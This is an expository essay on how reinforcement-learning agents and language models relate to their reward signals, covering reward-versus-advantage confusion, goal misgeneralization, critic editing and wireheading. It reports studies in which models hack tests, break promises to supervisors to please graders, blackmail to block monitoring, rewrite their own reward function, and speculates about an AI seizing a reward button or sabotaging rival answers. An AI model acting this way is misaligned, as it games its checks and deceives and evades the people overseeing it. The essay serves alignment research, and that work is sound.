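People infer each other's values every day by assuming that others are roughly like themselves. Brain data might help too, but only with a similar assumption. Consider a scientist who records the critic's reward estimate, r, in Ruth, whose brain responds to heroin but who doesn't take it and, on reflection, doesn't want it. The scientist could treat r as what Ruth wants and conclude that she keeps failing to take a drug she wants, or treat Ruth's considered opinion as what she wants and conclude that the response to heroin is irrelevant. She can't choose between these interpretations from the recordings alone.

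### Mistaking one quantity for another

Researchers who infer rewards from people's choices must also decide what those choices measure. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) examined a common method in which people compare two short stretches of behaviour. The method assumes that people prefer the stretch with more reward.

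Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and each step costs 1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The reward is −2 in both, so the method predicts that people will have no preference. Most people would prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues think that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available, a quantity that learning theorists call the advantage:

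advantage of an action = value of taking it − value of the best action

A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, while a step away has an advantage of −2 because the robot wastes that step and needs another to return. The two clips therefore score 0 and −4.

If researchers learned these numbers exactly and used them as rewards by mistake, it would do little harm. A robot that always took the best action would score 0 and any other course would score less, so the best behaviour would stay the same. But comparisons between clips of equal length reveal only differences, so the learned numbers may all be too high or too low by the same amount. If they were all 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal would earn 1.5 and a step away would earn -0.5. The robot could then earn 1 each time it stepped forward and back, so it would never reach the goal.

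Knox and colleagues found that in tasks of varying length, the mistaken method worked only if they added clips that continued after the task had ended, with no further reward. Even then, errors could bias the agent towards finishing too early or never finishing. Across 1,080 runs, whether going round in a circle earned a positive or negative total reward largely predicted which method would do better.

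The actor in an actor-critic model stores something similar to advantages, since it is trained on whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. A scientist who read Nora's actor could therefore predict much of what Nora does in familiar situations, but would be mistaken to treat the actor's numbers as the rewards Nora gets from the results.

Confusing reward with the critic's estimate, V, can be much worse. Marklund and colleagues describe a task with three situations. The agent usually waits in a situation that brings no reward. From there it can reach a stepping stone, which brings a reward of −1, and then a goal, which brings a large reward, M, and returns it to the start. The stepping stone has a high V because it leads to the goal, although being there is unpleasant.

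Let M be 100, and suppose the agent has a 1% chance of reaching the stepping stone at each step, so a full round takes 102 steps on average. Now suppose someone sees how valuable the stepping stone is and wrongly gives it a reward of 5.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going round through the goal | (100 − 1) ÷ 102 = 0.97 | (100 + 5) ÷ 102 = 1.03 |
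| Stays on the stepping stone | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the mistaken reward will stay on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a reward function learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

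Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with a number, β, between 0 and 1. Apart from changes of scale that make no difference to behaviour:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × V

They prove that even a small β leads to the worst possible behaviour if M is large enough and the goal is hard enough to reach again. They also show that the common method of learning from choices can produce a β of 1 when people compare single steps and take the future into account. A scientist who measured Alice's critic perfectly and used V as her reward function would make the same mistake. With β at 1 and the same 1% chance, the agent stays on the stepping stone whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01.

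## Giving an AI system preferences by rewarding it

The commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* also concluded from the heroin example that making an AI system prefer something is more complicated than giving that thing a high reward in an actor-critic model. An engineer has one advantage over the scientist who studied Ruth, because the engineer writes the reward function, but still has to predict what an agent trained on it will want.

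The heroin example supports part of this conclusion, since the agent almost never chose heroin even though it had the larger reward. A reward the agent never receives produces no errors, so it doesn't train the agent. It is harder to say what an agent learns to want when it does receive the reward.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal above everything else. He was disputing the common assumption that a system trained to get reward will end up wanting it. In his phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by changing the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. He also argued that a reward function does not describe how good outcomes are.

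Suppose someone eats pizza and enjoys the taste. Learning strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the first bite, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby. None of those thoughts has to be about reward. If the person were also thinking that pizza would activate their reward circuitry, learning would strengthen that thought too, and they would become a little more interested in reward for its own sake. Turner thinks this can happen but sees no reason to expect it by default.

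Turner also imagines an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Later the AI understands what the button does and considers pressing it. Doing so would gradually train the AI to press the button instead of binning rubbish, so an AI that cares about binning rubbish has no reason to start. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, remarked that the AI might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing what it cares about.

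Turner's essay then considers a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Some learning algorithms come with convergence theorems, which prove that under certain conditions the agent will end up with the best possible policy for its reward function. One such algorithm, value iteration, repeatedly updates the estimate for every situation:

new V(s) = the largest value of r + γV(next) among the available actions

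Suppose staying at home brings a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99. Staying there forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. The drug brings a reward of 1,000 but is 200 steps away, so from home it is worth 1,000 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 134. Each round of updates spreads the drug's value back by one step. After about 200 rounds it reaches home, and the agent's best policy is to set off for the drug.

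The theorem applies because value iteration updates every situation, including those the agent has never visited. An agent that learns from experience has a similar guarantee only if it keeps trying every action in every situation, and Turner points out that an AI that did so would quickly kill itself. A real agent that earns its reward at home may never make the trip. Much as with a person who has never taken heroin, its prediction errors then never reflect the drug, and its estimate for home stays at 100.

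In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which use reward to adjust the probabilities of actions directly. One such method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers have often used to train language models. The limit matters because a planning agent with an accurate model of its own reward could work out that the drug was worth the trip. Jacob Cannell similarly objected that an agent able to foresee how a reward would retrain it could also foresee the reward. But foreseeing a reward leads an agent to pursue it only if the agent chooses plans by their predicted reward. Turner later wrote that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation goes into searching through options when it acts.

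### An agent rewarded for collecting coins

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting a coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

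The reward function was correct, and the agent had received the reward many times, but it had learned to move right because moving right had always led to the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere if the training coins had been spread over the last fifth of each level. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward in training had been consistent with seeking either yellow objects or lines.

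The CoinRun study also compared the actor with the critic. The researchers ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then altered the game so the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an agent that looked one step ahead and compared the critic's estimates would have stopped there. The actual agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

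This is a cleaner counterexample than heroin to the claim that an agent's preferences are its critic's estimates. The critic's estimate was high at the same moment the agent acted against it, and no drug had interfered with learning. But the agent did not plan, and Herd already accepts that an actor can act without input from the critic. Walls had also been solid throughout the agent's training, so neither the actor nor the critic had learned anything about walking through them.

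### Editing the critic

Herd hoped to avoid guessing what a reward would teach an AI system. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, he proposes that engineers first let the system learn a good deal about the world, then prompt it to think about something like human flourishing and press a "set value to max" button. The button would strengthen the connections to the critic from every concept active at that moment.

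If the system chooses plans by its critic's estimates, editing those estimates would change its choices immediately. Suppose the critic puts a plan that helps people at 2 and another plan at 5. Raising the first estimate to 10 would make the system choose the helpful plan. An actor that chooses from stored action preferences would keep acting as before, and so would the CoinRun agent if someone had edited its critic to value coins.

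The edit would reach such an actor only through later prediction errors, and the same process would undo it. Suppose an agent can go to a situation where it helps someone and receives a reward of 1. The critic's estimates for the choice point and for helping are both 1. Engineers raise the estimate for helping to 10, and the agent then chooses to help every time. With no discounting, a learning rate of 0.1, and errors that change only the latest choice, the numbers develop like this:

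| Visits since the edit | Critic's estimate for helping | Critic's estimate at the choice point | Change in the actor's preference for going to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | +0.9 |
| 10 | 4.14 | 4.49 | +3.49 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.79 | +1.79 |
| 50 | 1.05 | 1.26 | +0.26 |

On the first visit, going to help produces an error of 10 − 1 = 9, which strengthens that choice. The reward then produces an error of 1 − 10 = −9, which starts to correct the edited estimate. The new preference peaks at about the tenth visit and has almost disappeared by the fiftieth.

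Engineers could stop the critic from revising its estimate for helping. The preference for going to help would then settle 9 points higher, but every act of help would produce a large negative error. If one way of helping earned 1 and another earned 0, the errors would be −9 and −10. The agent would reliably go to help, but under the simplest learning rule it would end up choosing the better way only about 53% of the time. Fuller versions of the algorithm avoid this near-random choice on average.

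Herd acknowledges that engineers would also have to evoke the right concepts, decide what they really want the system to value, and deal with any change in its values after they had lost control of it. CoinRun illustrates the difficulty of evoking the right concepts. Anyone watching the training levels would have thought that the critic valued coins. Pressing Herd's button while the agent was looking at a coin in those levels would have raised the value of the wall as well.

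Many current language models have no critic to edit. Developers who train a model with PPO usually use a critic, but they normally discard it afterwards and release only the actor. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way of training models to reason, uses no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the good answers get +0.5 and become more likely, while the bad ones get −0.5 and become less likely. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores. The average takes the place of V for that question, and no part of the model has to learn it.

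Herd wrote in 2023 that he was unsure whether ChatGPT used a critic. He also argued that a powerful critic would make a system more capable, which would give developers a separate reason to build one. His proposal can't be applied to an existing model that lacks a critic, because there would be nothing to adjust.

### The same reward under different instructions

A reward function does not specify what a system wants, because training on the same function can produce different wants, as Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs*. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available language model, on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. A correct program would fail, but the model could get the reward by cheating, known as reward hacking, for example by ending the program before the tests ran.

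In one condition, the instructions added that the model's only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable in this case. Models learned to cheat with or without this permission. The researchers then tested the models for other misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to block a monitoring system or framing a colleague, and averaged ten measures of it into one score. The five models that had cheated without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had cheated with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

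MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this contrast in 2025. But Golechha and colleagues repeated the work on other models in 2026 and found no measurable benefit from giving permission, so the effect may depend on the model or the training environment.

The extra instruction appeared only during training, so the model may have learned to cheat when that instruction is present and to behave normally otherwise. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the technique in roughly this way, as moving the triggers for bad behaviour out of the range of prompts a model ordinarily receives. This explanation is simpler than the idea that permission changed what cheating meant to the model. Under either explanation, the reward function was the same and the resulting dispositions differed.

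Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after the reward training, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than those of the models that had cheated without permission.

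A different set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, models trained on these documents based their answers to ethical questions much more on consequences. Learning to cheat had barely changed such answers in models that were not trained on the documents. What a model has already learned therefore affects what it learns from a reward, and its stated opinions can be a poor guide to the result.

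### Whether trained systems come to pursue reward

None of this rules out a system that wants reward itself. Training favours systems that get a lot of reward, and trying to get reward is a good way to get it. But Turner had already argued that training favours pursuing anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly. If the goal is the only red object, for example, that includes going to red objects. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people do not care about that above all else.

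Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered in the comments that reward and the intended task rarely match perfectly. Where they differ, a policy of doing whatever brings reward earns more reward than a policy of completing the task, so he expected training to find it. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer the rater will like. Christiano also thought people were weak evidence for Turner's view, because human brains do much besides search for rewarding behaviour.

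Steve Byrnes preferred the softer claim that an agent will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward. It may come to care about the task first, and a clever agent could then avoid experiences that would make it care about reward instead. This depends on what the agent happens to learn early on.

Turner has since withdrawn an argument on that point. In 2022 he argued that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system thought about reward early in training, when it would know nothing about reward. This seems right for people, who love their friends long before they hear of dopamine. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can be present from the start of reinforcement learning and be strengthened by it. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in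 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

In 2026, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extended the hypothesis to several similar goals. Reward is a plausible goal because it is simple and applies to every training task, but some alternatives share these features. A system might care about the reward for a whole task, about the rewards that follow each action, or about developers choosing it for real work. When training gives one reward at the end of a task, the first two goals lead to identical behaviour, so the training cannot favour one over the other.

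The third goal would matter most if developers ran what Redwood calls an honest test, truthfully offering a system full control of its own training inside a sealed environment. A system that cares about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum if it believes the offer. A system that wants developers to choose it for real work should decline, because accepting would expose it. Redwood considers it far from certain that any of these goals will arise.

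GRPO could favour a system that prefers to do better than its rivals. In the example with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, each good answer gets +0.5. If the system could sabotage one good answer while producing the other, the scores would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average would fall to 0.25, and the remaining good answer would get +0.75, although its reward would still be 1.

### Exploiting a test and wanting reward

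A model may cheat on a test without seeking reward. It may have learned a narrow trick, such as skipping any test that looks difficult, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one.

Turner points to a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. By his count, it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. That supports his view, but the model was far less capable than current ones, and rewriting the reward function is only one way to pursue reward.

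*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model has a broader concern with graders, the automated processes that score its work. A model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to satisfy the developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should write in different styles.

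The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, saved at successive stages of its reinforcement learning. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more. The researchers also wrote documents about honesty. In the test that followed, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

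| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the main effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty then depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward.

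The graders' preferences were invented, so the models were acting on what they had read about reward. Hearing about cocaine doesn't make Byrnes want it, but the late version of o3 changed its behaviour just from reading about what graders reward. If that result holds more generally, a language model can pursue a reward it has never received. A critic that learns only from experience would give it no reason to do so.

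Højmark and colleagues also found that learning to exploit tests can make a model more responsive to graders' preferences in general. Copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

These models still do not meet Turner's definition. Breaking the promise both finished the task and satisfied the grader, and following a grader's taste in code is not the same as tampering with the reward signal. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

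Newer models also show signs of attending to graders. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal traces of this attention in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This intervention somewhat resembles Herd's proposal to edit a system's values from inside, but Anthropic altered a representation of the grader, not an estimate of future reward.

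### Once an agent has tried it

Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting directly on the mechanism that delivers it, as an animal might do with an electrode in its brain. Byrnes expects it to be an attractor for systems that keep learning while they work. Before such a system has tried wireheading, it judges the plan by its existing reward estimates, which may well be low. After it tries wireheading, the estimates rise and it will want to do it again, as with an addictive drug.

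Byrnes imagines an agent that loves having a certain button pressed. Someone suggests that it cut into the wall and join the wires behind the button. The agent could reject this as a terrible plan, because the plan would destroy the thing the agent loves and make the agent stop caring.

Another participant thought the balance was too delicate, because a simple agent would be satisfied with a video of the button, a slightly cleverer one would insist on the real button, and one cleverer still would notice the wire. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would get no reward from the video and would lose interest, like a depressed woman who puts on the jazz she used to love, feels nothing, and turns it off. He also denied that loving the button is a false belief that a cleverer agent would correct.

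If developers freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, a single episode of wireheading after release will not retrain it. The risk is greater during training and in systems that never stop learning. In those cases, a low estimate of the reward from wireheading protects an agent only until it tries wireheading, perhaps by accident. Daniel Filan noted that training in a complicated environment also tends to reward trying new things in case they turn out well. Turner advised keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can understand what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from their children until they understand addiction.
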